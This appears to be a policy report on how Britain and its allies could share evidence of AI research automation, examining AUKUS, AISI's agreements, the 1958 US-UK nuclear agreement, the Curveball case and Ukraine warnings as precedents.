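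Recent Pillar II work has shifted towards maritime technology. In May 2026 the three defence ministers chose equipment for underwater drones as Pillar II's first "signature project", with delivery from 2027, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* (2026). Britain will lead development of three of the payloads, including a sonar, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*. ASPI, an Australian defence think tank, warns in *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) that Pillar II risks producing activity without consistently delivering equipment that forces can use.

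Britain and the United States announced a separate defence partnership on AI and autonomy in September 2026. It links the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Both offices are used to handling secrets, but their shared work is on protecting infrastructure and making military systems work together. The British government had published no timetable, budget or list of projects, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

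### What the AUKUS export exemption covers

The most concrete result of AUKUS for technology sharing is an exemption from American arms export rules. Normally, an American company needs a State Department licence to send a foreigner anything on the US Munitions List, including technical data. Since September 2024, most transfers among the three AUKUS countries have needed no licence. The recipient must be a national government department or an approved organisation, known as an authorised user, and the transfer must stay within the three countries' territory. AISI appears to qualify because it is part of a British government department.

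The US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) confirms that the exemption covers classified items. By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users. The department found that about 18% of the licence requests it examined over three months concerned technology that the exemption excludes. It handled those requests in 16.6 days on average. A recipient still needs American approval to pass an item on to a fourth country.

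The exemption would do little to help share evidence of AI research automation. It waives only the State Department's licence, which a figure such as Company A's 40% would not need. The Trade Secrets Act and originator control would still apply. eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* also requires senders of classified material to follow the usual security rules.

The rules could become a problem if Washington decided that a method of automating research was itself a military technology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Excluded Technology List* does not specifically exclude AI models, but it does exclude everything in the last category of the Munitions List, which is for items that fit nowhere else, unless the State Department specifically makes an item eligible. An AI research method would probably fall into that category, which would block licence-free sharing with Britain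 and Australia by default.

The AUKUS ministers promised in May 2026 to narrow the exclusions. Two older treaties, on defence trade with Britain and Australia, also allow some transfers without a licence, and they too concern military goods and services. The British treaty took effect in April 2012, according to the US State Department's *Implementation of the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2013).

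### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments said they intended to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including by "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities" and exchanging staff. Those capabilities could easily include the ability to do AI research.

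The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* creates no legal obligations, commits no money and has no provision for classified information. It was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, so a disagreement about farm products could delay cooperation on AI.

The United States suspended its Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in December 2025, within three months of signing it. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said that Britain had to make substantial progress in trade talks before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had tentatively restarted work on nuclear projects. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its account in CNA's *US-UK tech deal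 cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Financial Times also said that the AI and quantum parts were not advancing, according to a summary by the Russian state news agency, RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026).

*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still described the revival as partial in late October. The governments had not settled their disputes over Britain's online safety rules and its 2% tax on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. The US government had threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. A British minister who used the deal to ask for American test results would be doing so while the two governments were negotiating these disputes.

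The suspension did not formally affect the institutes' own 2024 memorandum, because the deal leaves existing agreements unchanged. The stalled deal therefore did little to hinder Britain's sharing of evidence about AI, and reviving it fully would not help much either.

### AISI's agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway

Britain has also made agreements about AI with countries that have no leading AI company. On 25 May 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Australia that links AISI to the Australian AI Safety Institute, which was still being set up. The two countries aim to "share information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks" and do research together, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security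 risks* adds that the institutes may exchange staff. Neither government's summary mentions classified material, company data or passing information to third countries.

On 13 October, the day after Narayan announced that AISI would keep its access to American models, Britain and Canada renewed the partnership they began in 2024. They promised regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities and agreed to explore coordinated tests. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will also improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

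Britain and Canada already had those channels, and the word "appropriate" lets officials decide case by case when to use them. Still, the phrase gives British and Canadian officials a public reason to treat AI model capabilities as a subject for secret reporting. The Australian summaries contain nothing similar, although Australia is also in the Five Eyes.

Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* with Britain on 12 November, promising to explore "exchanging knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems". The two countries also want the British military's AI taskforce and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI to work more closely on joint development and testing. According to the Cabinet Office's text, the statement creates no rights or obligations under domestic or international law.

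| Agreement | Binding? | Covers classified information? | Names AI capabilities? | Known exchange of evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General security agreements | Yes | Yes | No | None public |
| AUKUS Pillar II | The export exemption is American law; the rest is mainly political | Yes, with exclusions | Military AI only | Models and data for drones |
| Technology Prosperity Deal | No | No provision | Yes | None known |
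| UK–Australia memorandum | Almost certainly not | Not in the public summaries | Yes | None known |
| UK–Canada partnership | Almost certainly not | Refers sensitive reporting to Five Eyes channels | Yes | None known |
| UK–Norway statement | No | No provision | Yes | None known |

The pattern probably reflects who negotiated the agreements. Defence and foreign ministries wrote the ones that cover classified information, mainly to buy, sell and use military equipment. Technology ministers signed the AI agreements, which let institutes work together without waiting for lawyers or parliaments. Officials can combine the two kinds, as Britain and Canada seem to intend. They could share a classified report on a model's research ability under the security rules, as part of their work in the AI partnership.

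### May AISI tell Canberra?

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model from Company A, the hypothetical American developer, and the model completes six of ten research tasks. During the test, a company engineer tells AISI staff that AI agents now lead 40% of the company's research. Australian officials would want to know both facts, and the May 2026 memorandum seems to encourage AISI to share them.

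The memorandum's wording is broad enough to cover both pieces of evidence. The test score is plainly information about an emerging capability. The 40% describes how a company works, but an official could reasonably call it information about a risk. However, the two governments only "aim" to share, and Company A did not sign the memorandum, so a British promise to Australia does not release Britain from a promise to the company.

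AISI would probably need Company A's consent to pass on either fact, because of its contract and its legal duty of confidence. That duty has an exception for disclosures in the public interest, and AISI could argue that a warning to a close ally qualified. A court would probably ask whether a vaguer warning to Canberra would have been enough. Even if the court sided with AISI, the company might deny it access to its next model.

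Originator control in its strict sense would not apply to these facts, because AISI learned them from a company, not another government. It would apply if AISI's report included a CAISI result or an NSA intercept. AISI would then need American permission to send that part to Canberra, and the safest course would be to keep the American material in a separate annex so that it did not delay the rest.

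British officials could classify their own assessment and send it to Canberra through Five Eyes intelligence channels. This would protect the assessment from leaks, but AISI would still be bound by its promise to Company A and would need the company's consent to share its secret. The same problem would arise with Ottawa.

Without that consent, AISI could tell Australian officials how it designs most of its tests, repeat what Company A had already published, and perhaps say that some unreleased models were doing better at research tasks than those on sale. Even that last statement might identify the company, since only a few developers make such models. The officials would receive something close to an American tearline, but they would also know AISI's methods and could later run the same tasks on the released model.

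The easiest remedy is for AISI to ask the company for consent before the test. AISI's contracts could allow it to share certain results with named allied institutes, under the same confidentiality rules, a fixed number of days after a test. A company might accept this for scores but refuse it for anything about its own research.

### The case for a dedicated agreement

A binding agreement on AI evidence could settle these questions in advance, as Britain and the United States did for nuclear weapons design in 1958. It could specify the kinds of evidence each side would share, such as test results, laboratory records and assessments of foreign research. It could require each government to tell the other when it was withholding something important, as the UKUSA partners promised to do for methods. It could also give company secrets legal protection in both countries, which might make companies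 more willing to consent.

Its main benefit would be speed. If AI research is accelerating, the evidence may be useful to an ally for only a few months, so it would be better to settle markings and contracts beforehand.

However, the agreement could take too long. The AUKUS partners announced their plans in September 2021, and the main export exemption took effect three years later, after Congress had changed the law. The final rule followed in December 2025. Governments and many arms companies wanted that exemption, which allowed the companies to sell more equipment. AI companies would gain much less from letting foreign governments see how they do research.

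A dedicated agreement could also make some sharing harder. The AI institutes now publish many test results and discuss methods freely. If governments created a classified channel for evidence of research automation, cautious officials might send ordinary results through it too, and scientists without clearances would lose access to them.

Companies hold most of the evidence of AI research automation, and governments cannot share evidence under an agreement if neither has it. Britain and the United States might therefore make more progress by first improving their existing arrangements. Without a treaty, they could add consent clauses to testing contracts and a line about classified reporting to the AI memoranda, as Britain and Canada have done.

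### An allied AI project

Belfield proposes a far more ambitious partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together. The partners would concentrate the largest training runs at facilities with strong security, and participants would gain access to scarce AI chips. They would begin with a pilot, increase their investment gradually if it went well, and eventually absorb other projects. Belfield argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project led by a single state or by large technology companies.

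The project would solve much of the problem of sharing evidence of research automation, although Belfield does not propose it for that purpose. Allied engineers would work beside the AI agents, see which experiments the agents chose, and notice when people stopped checking their work. They could then report to their own governments from direct experience instead of relying on a summary. The project would reveal much less about companies that stayed outside it, and nothing about a laboratory in China.

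Cost is the most obvious objection. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 might need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. By comparison, companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the Technology Prosperity Deal, and Kirkwood reports that some of the pledges have since been abandoned. Few allies could pay for a large share of such a project, and the US government might see little reason to give equal access to partners who paid for a small share.

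Belfield's proposal to pool money and chips also assumes that computing power will keep driving AI progress, and Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case. Research automation could undermine that assumption. If AI agents keep speeding up research, as METR found they were doing at Anthropic, a private laboratory with better research methods could overtake an allied project with more chips.

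Espionage is a serious risk because the project would put the most valuable models and methods in one place, with staff from several countries. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not the best state hackers. A joint project could have much better security than a company, and governments could vet all the staff. But each participating country would give foreign intelligence services more people to recruit and more offices to break into.

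American reluctance may be the hardest obstacle. The administration eased its 2026 restrictions on foreign access to American models within weeks, so its position can change. But it was reluctant to let allied scientists test finished models, and a joint project would also show them how those models are made.

Washington needs allies' cooperation to control chip exports, and in return they could ask for places in a small pilot. A few dozen cleared researchers from allied countries would work with one advanced model at a secure American site, which would cost very little compared with a training run. They could watch the model do research for months, far longer than AISI's tests have usually lasted.

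## The 1958 US–UK nuclear agreement as a precedent

British and American scientists worked together on the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, stopped sharing most of their work in 1946, and began exchanging nuclear weapon designs in 1958 under an agreement that is still in force. The United States has since declassified much of the record of the first meetings, so this case shows unusually clearly how one state came to give another its most secret technical evidence.

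### From partners to strangers, 1941 to 1950

Britain initially led the United States in atomic bomb research. In July 1941 the Maud Committee, a group of senior British scientists, set out the steps needed to build a uranium bomb. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British then showed little interest in President Roosevelt's offer of a joint project because they thought they were ahead in the science. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, feared that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset", and the Americans were now reluctant to let British scientists join the project.

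The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 ended the standoff between the United States and Britain. The two countries pooled their work, and each promised not to pass information to third parties or use the bomb without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt told nobody in his government and the United States did not keep the promise.

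President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. It protected a new category of information, Restricted Data, which covered civilian as well as military uses of atomic energy. Passing it on could carry the death penalty. The original bill had offered some scientific exchange with other countries, but while Congress was considering it, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal, later went to prison. The drafters retitled one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

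Britain secretly began its own weapons programme in January 1947. A limited deal in 1948 gave the United States more uranium and Britain some technical information, but not weapon designs. After the first Soviet test in 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration. In early 1950, Klaus Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Britain's Harwell atomic research centre, confessed that he had passed bomb secrets from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, to the Soviet Union. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, wrote that the talks went into a "deep freezer" and did not resume while he was in office.

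The Fuchs case was only part of the reason for the break. The 1946 Act was already an obstacle, and Brown thinks a joint programme had little chance. But the case strengthened American doubts about British security, and another eight years passed before the two countries exchanged designs. Fuchs could do so much damage because he understood what he was reading. A government that wants an ally to judge its evidence must show it to people with similar expertise, and vetting does not always identify the disloyal ones.

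### How Britain showed that it could build the weapons

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. A 1954 American law allowed some sharing of information on defence plans and training, but the agreement that followed excluded weapon design and manufacture, as the defence minister told MPs (Hansard, 1956).

Norris (1992), in *Questions on the British H-Bomb*, describes how Royal Air Force crews, by agreement with Washington, flew through the clouds from American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific in 1954 and collected debris. Norris thinks the samples may have given British scientists clues to the American design.

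Britain began testing its own hydrogen bombs in May 1957. The government announced a success, but the journalist Chapman Pincher later wrote that he had learned in secret that the first three had been "something of a flop". Reporters watched one of these tests, but all except one wrote their eyewitness accounts before the explosion, from a military briefing. According to *Britain Goes Nuclear*, the first real success came on 8 November, with a yield of 1.8 megatons. Norris, writing while the programme's history was still secret, thought it came in April 1958. Whichever date is right, anyone who judged British ability from the newspapers would have overrated it for months.

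On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans felt vulnerable. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?", and proposed that their countries pool their efforts. Later that month the two leaders issued a Declaration of Common Purpose, which promised closer cooperation. The political decision to cooperate came two weeks before Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test, though five years after its first atomic test.

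The Americans still wanted to know what the British could do. William Penney, who led British weapon design, recalled that in autumn 1957 they asked Britain to explain how far it had got, and gave a "half-promise" of cooperation if the work was technically good.

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, remembered a meeting, possibly part of this process, where the British hinted that they had more than an ordinary fission bomb. He asked only for the device's weight, size and outward shape. A diplomat would have learned almost nothing from the answers, but Bradbury saw that the British had found the same principle as the American designers, and he hastily asked for a recess.

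### The "substantial progress" condition

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme, proposed changes to the law in January 1958. Congress held 11 days of hearings, and Eisenhower signed the amendments on 2 July. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and it took effect on 4 August, according to the UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958).

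Under the amended Act, the United States could give an ally secret weapon design information to help it build better weapons only if:

- the information was necessary to improve the ally's ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons
- the ally had already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", in the words of the statute on GovInfo, the US government's publications site
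- the president determined that sharing would promote the common defence and security without unreasonable risk

For the second condition, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy required an ally to be able to make a variety of weapons in its own facilities. Knowing the theory or testing a few bombs would not be enough. Britain was the only ally that could meet this standard in 1958. France did not test a bomb until 1960.

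The condition served American interests. It kept the United States from helping new countries get the bomb. It also limited what the United States could lose by sharing, since an ally that already built such weapons would probably solve the remaining problems itself. Eisenhower had told Congress that it was "wasteful" for allies to spend talent and money on problems their friends had already solved.

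Other allies that had not built a bomb could receive secret nuclear information for narrower purposes, such as training troops or judging what an enemy could do. Macmillan told MPs that the amended law still barred the transfer of complete weapons or finished nuclear components, even to Britain, according to Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*.

Britain also had to give something up. In August 1958 Eisenhower was about to announce a suspension of nuclear tests, which would have left Britain not knowing how to make its warheads lighter or protect them against attack. In *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower*, Macmillan offered to accept the suspension "with a clear conscience" if the United States supplied this information. Eisenhower replied that he would have no difficulty certifying such an exchange, according to the State Department's *Telegram 1969 to London* (1958). An ally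 that Washington asked to restrain its AI industry could reasonably make a similar request.

### The first expert meetings, August and September 1958

Officials moved quickly once the law allowed it. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked for approval of the first exchange on 19 August, and Eisenhower gave it two days later. The AEC's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee* (1958) dates the first meeting, in Washington, to 25–27 August, but Vance's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower* (1958) gives 27–29 August. Vance is probably right, because Eisenhower's telegram of 20 August put the start on the following Wednesday, 27 August.

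Working weapon designers attended the August and September meetings alongside officials. The participants included Sir William Cook, who managed Britain's hydrogen bomb programme, and Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the American design. Two American generals responsible for nuclear weapons also attended.

According to the commission, the Americans went first, handing over a written report and describing their current weapons in more detail aloud, including their size, yield, nuclear material and mechanical design. The British gave the same kinds of information about their own weapons and explained what they planned to develop. After the agenda was finished, they volunteered how far their research had progressed, including two advanced small fission devices. Vance told Eisenhower that the British "went further" than the Americans had.

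Each side had disclosed enough in August to show the other that a fuller exchange was worthwhile. The second meeting, in Albuquerque from 15 to 17 September, was much more detailed. The Americans provided blueprints, material specifications, and theoretical and experimental results for several warheads. The British provided similar information about their high-yield fission bomb, a 2,200-pound hydrogen bomb and several other designs, some of them still on paper.

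The American experts then wrote a fairly precise assessment of British two-stage hydrogen bombs. They judged that the bombs matched what the United States had known in about 1954–55. Compared with the American level of 1956, the British were "about the same or somewhat better" on one design feature, which is still secret. The Americans did not want to adopt any complete British weapon, but they were interested in several British developments, including a technique new to their own designers.

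They also found two gaps in the British work. The British had done little to make their weapons "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental explosion at a single point in the conventional explosive would not set off a nuclear explosion. They also seemed not to realise that plutonium from fuel left longer in their power reactors could be used in weapons. A summary of American research would probably not have revealed either gap, because neither side would have known to ask about it.

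There is less evidence of what the British thought of the Americans. Macmillan wrote in his diary on 1 September that Britain was in some respects as advanced as the United States or more so, and that the Americans had "thought interchange of information would be all give". He had fought for the agreement and had good reason to want it to look like a partnership of equals. The American assessment, which put the British about three years behind on hydrogen bombs, is probably more accurate.

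British ministers seem to have trusted the information they received. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *British Defence Policy To Be Reappraised*, the Daily Express reported in December that ministers were delighted by how much they had been given and had decided to reappraise Britain's long-term plans for nuclear war.

*Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, is more sceptical, attributing the close relationship to British bluff and the work of one gifted physicist, John Ward. Britain was bluffing in the summer of 1957, but the bluff could hardly have survived the exchange of blueprints in Albuquerque, and by then Britain had working hydrogen bombs. The article argues more convincingly that Britain began making American designs as its own and that the United States gained substantial power over British nuclear policy. By May 1961 Britain had produced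 a modified version of the American Mark 28 hydrogen bomb.

### Checking each other's estimates

In October 1958 the United States and Britain met to discuss intelligence on foreign weapons tests. The Americans presented what they had concluded about British tests from a distance, then compared it with the true British data, which showed them how accurate their methods were. The two countries also compared their estimates of Soviet tests. Norris quotes the commission's finding of "remarkable agreement", even where their methods differed. This agreement gave the Americans more confidence in their estimates of the Soviet programme.

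This meeting is a closer precedent for a warning about AI than the exchange of blueprints is, because it was meant to establish what a rival could do, and neither side needed to teach the other how to build anything.

### The working groups

In April 1959 a conference in London chose 15 technical areas for study by Joint Working Groups of British and American specialists. Officials added, changed or closed groups at larger review meetings, known as Stocktakes, which were initially held several months apart. Subjects of the exchanges included computer codes, uranium corrosion and ways of putting out plutonium fires.

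Release also became more routine. In September 1959 Eisenhower allowed the commission and the Defense Department to approve exchanges jointly without seeking his approval each time. By September 1961 the US had made 16 formal decisions to release design information to Britain, or about one every ten weeks. The specialists therefore did not have to renegotiate the whole relationship to discuss a new subject.

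The groups' successors still exist. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*, most of the scientific exchange is now between three American laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The two governments had to renew the agreement's provisions on transferring nuclear materials and equipment every few years until a 2024 amendment removed the expiry date.

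### How far the comparison with AI holds

Judging evidence about nuclear weapons or AI research automation takes people who work in the field. Bradbury needed three facts to recognise a hydrogen bomb, and an experienced AI engineer might need only a few pages of a research log to see how much of the research AI agents were directing. Specialists can also ask questions that officials would not think of, and notice what the other side has missed.

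The American government controlled the nuclear evidence. The legal category of Restricted Data can cover a private person's work as well as the government's, so a company that designed a bomb could not treat the design as an ordinary trade secret. Eisenhower could approve the release of a warhead design in two days because no company could refuse. No law comparable to the Restricted Data rules covers AI companies' research records.

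AI evidence also goes out of date much faster. British knowledge that was about three years behind still interested American designers in 1958, but a three-year-old test of an AI model would reveal little about the newest models. The first expert meeting took place almost 11 months after Sputnik. The share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in little more than half that time.

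### Is AISI the Aldermaston of AI?

The British designers of 1958 worked at Aldermaston, the government's nuclear weapons centre. Britain has no leading AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. AISI is the British government's closest equivalent to Aldermaston as a source of expertise.

The argument for treating AISI's skill as equivalent starts from 1958, when Britain had to understand what it received and offer something useful in return, but did not have to match the United States. AISI can check American results with its own tests, and its work on companies' safeguards gives it something to offer. A government that wants an ally to believe a claim about what AI can do needs that ally to have good testers, whether or not the ally could build the model.

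The argument against using the agreement as a precedent is that Aldermaston built the weapons it understood, and Washington could not take them away. In September 2026, by contrast, the White House could ask American companies to withhold new models from AISI. Britain could also have solved many of the remaining weapons problems alone, so American secrecy would mainly have wasted British money. AISI would find it much harder to work out how Anthropic has sped up its research, and the company would lose a real advantage if the method leaked. Testing finished models also takes different skills from running a laboratory that makes them.

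I think the case for sharing with Britain depends on the type of evidence. AISI is qualified to judge test results and could probably check an American estimate of what a foreign model can do. It has shown less ability to judge a laboratory's research methods, and the United States would have good reason to ask what Britain could offer in exchange for those methods.

A law that copied the "substantial progress" condition for AI would need careful wording. Requiring an ally to have built a leading model would probably exclude all of America's Five Eyes partners. If the law instead required skilled testers, Britain would qualify now and others could within a few years. The 1958 law's looser rule for information about enemies may be the better model for sharing a warning, since it let allies without a bomb learn what Soviet bombs could do.

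Governments could also copy the method of the October 1958 meeting. British and American analysts would separately estimate how much of an American company's research was automated, using only the kinds of evidence they could collect on a foreign laboratory. The company would then show them the true figures. If both estimates were close to those figures, each team would have more reason to trust the other's estimate for a laboratory in China. In 1958 the British government could supply the true figures itself, but here the company would have to agree to reveal them.

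## When allies believed shared intelligence and when they did not: Iraq and Ukraine

British and American weapon designers could question each other directly in 1958, but intelligence services seldom get to question each other's informants. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American analysts accepted a false story from a man whom German intelligence would not let them interview. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States accurately warned its allies, but the French and German governments doubted the warning.

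### Curveball's reports

American agencies knew little about Iraq's biological weapons by the late 1990s, especially after UN inspectors left in 1998. They had badly underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to repeat the mistake. In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer, whom American agencies code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories.

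Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, controlled the source known as Curveball and passed what he said to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The fullest account of what happened next is the *Case Study* on Iraq by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The study does not name Germany.

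The BND would not let the Americans question Curveball. It told them he refused to speak to Americans and did not know English. The commission describes only one American meeting with him before the war, in May 2000, when a Defense Department officer working with the CIA tried to find out whether he had been near a biological weapons accident, as he claimed. The result was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

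Nobody on the American side took responsibility for checking him. The DIA's human intelligence branch saw itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe the reports. The analysts could judge only whether the story was technically plausible, and it was. American contractors reproduced the design he described and found that it worked, which showed that a mobile germ factory could exist but was no evidence that Iraq had one.

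In early 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it officially continued to back his reports. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used, but analysts guessed that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites.

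According to the commission, analysts started with a reasonable hypothesis that Iraq still had hidden weapons, and came to presume it was true. They then treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. A government convinced that a foreign laboratory was hiding its use of AI agents could easily reason the same way.

In October 2002 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. In earlier estimates they had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In this one they stated with "high confidence" that it had them, and attributed the finding on mobile factories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and three other people had supplied one each. The DIA had already declared one of the three a fabricator, but had not recalled his report. Policymakers who read the estimate could not tell that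 nearly all of this evidence came from one man.

### How the claim reached the United Nations

In autumn 2002 a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the BND and asked again for access to Curveball. According to the division chief, the German replied that a meeting would be a waste of time, and that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would publicly deny all this to avoid embarrassment.

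The CIA made a formal request for access in December. The BND refused to let the Americans check the claim themselves but agreed that they could use it publicly if they protected the source.

CIA officials argued about Curveball on 19 December. An operations officer objected that nobody had vetted him. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting relied on the analyst, who knew the case best. In late January the CIA asked the BND for transcripts of its interviews, and three days later CIA officers in Germany were still trying to get them. They warned headquarters to think very carefully before using an unverifiable claim on such an important subject.

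On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to make more. He held up a vial of powder to show how little could kill thousands, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Powell and his staff had spent days removing doubtful claims from the speech, but the commission found no evidence that anyone had told him of the doubts about Curveball. Who failed to tell him is still disputed. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, and its deputy director, John McLaughlin, but neither remembered a warning.

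The Germans later blamed the Americans. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, five senior BND officials said Curveball had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's account, in which he claimed to have been present at a production run when an accident killed 12 workers. By the time they spoke to the newspaper, the BND officials had good reason to distance themselves from the war. But if Curveball's claims did become stronger as they passed from one service to another, the analysts in Washington could not have noticed without the transcripts.

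The CIA first questioned Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion. He could not explain the wall. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident, and his old supervisors confirmed that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. Two trailers captured by soldiers turned out to be for making hydrogen. The CIA and the DIA recalled all his reports.

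### The American and British inquiries

The WMD Commission told the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and the agencies' failure to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' assessments.

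The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that in July 2004 a British committee under Lord Butler, a former Cabinet Secretary, faulted the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) for relying too heavily on questionable human sources without checking them properly. The committee also criticised officials for not making the limits of the intelligence clear. One of MI6's main sources had passed on hearsay from his circle, and MI6 had withdrawn the reports of another, according to a press account on the Global Policy Forum's website. Two sources that MI6 still considered reliable had sent less worrying reports. Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians, though he thought officials had pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits", according to an Acronym Institute summary.

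Butler also found that MI6 had restricted one important report so tightly that the defence ministry's weapons experts never saw it. The report helped persuade Britain's senior intelligence committee that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons, and MI6 later withdrew it.

The agreement between London and Washington had seemed to strengthen the case for war. But the press account also mentions a flawed report on biological agents from a "liaison service", which was almost certainly Curveball's material. The two governments' agreement about germ factories therefore rested partly on one informant. A foreign service that Washington consulted in 2002 was also receiving his reports.

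The mistake damaged American credibility for years. Byman found that some Australian analysts still cite Iraq when they worry that their country depends too much on American intelligence. French and German officials also cited Iraq when the United States warned them about Ukraine.

### What Washington shared about Ukraine

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021 and then withdrew some, but left other troops and equipment near the border. The Intercept (2022) reports that American analysts realised this would make a later mobilisation easier. In October the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, and the CIA director, Bill Burns, showed the president's cabinet evidence of a Russian plan to invade with 175,000 troops. According to The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*, the evidence included satellite images, intercepted messages and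 human sources, but did not show when the invasion would begin.

President Biden told Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron about the threat in private at the G20 summit on 30 October, but both were sceptical. *Open-eyed yet Cautious* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) describes the campaign that followed as unprecedented, with American officials reviewing and declassifying intelligence exceptionally fast to share it with the Five Eyes and NATO. Britain sent its own warnings. On 3 December the Washington Post published satellite images and the main American findings. In January officials revealed that Russia was planning to stage a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war.

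The figure of 175,000 Russian soldiers was partly a prediction. "Operation Overshare" (2022), a *Harper's* article critical of the disclosures, points out that American officials counted about 70,000 near Ukraine at the time and expected the rest to arrive. An ally with good satellites could check the 70,000 but had to trust American judgement for the other 105,000.

The Americans also could not share how they knew what Russia intended. A French military officer told Sweijs and colleagues that his side suspected Washington of lying about having more precise intelligence. Allies received something like a tearline, a summary that agencies write to protect a source, and pictures they could mostly have taken themselves.

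### Why Paris and Berlin doubted the invasion

The best evidence on the allies' reasoning comes from *Western Blind Spot* (2025), a report by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank whose researchers interviewed 44 senior officials in five countries and at NATO. The officials were explaining a mistake after the event and may have remembered their reasons as better than they were, but they were fairly frank about having been wrong.

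French intelligence could see the Russian build-up. "We have seen exactly the same thing", a senior foreign ministry official recalled in Sweijs and colleagues' *Diplomacy at All Costs* (2025). But the French could not establish for themselves whether Putin meant to use the troops. French intelligence judged that an invasion would be very costly and risky for Russia. Another foreign ministry official said that Paris had worried far more about economic coercion, infiltration and attempts to weaken President Volodymyr Zelensky through Ukraine's oligarchs. French officials also thought at first that the force was too small to take Ukraine. French defence officials ran war games with outside experts, who considered a large invasion very unlikely.

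In January 2022, new American and British intelligence showed that Russia was assembling what it would need for a major offensive. The French changed their minds about the Russian army and now thought it could overrun Ukraine in days. That removed one of their two reasons for doubting that Russia would invade. They continued to doubt it because they still believed the war would do Putin too much harm.

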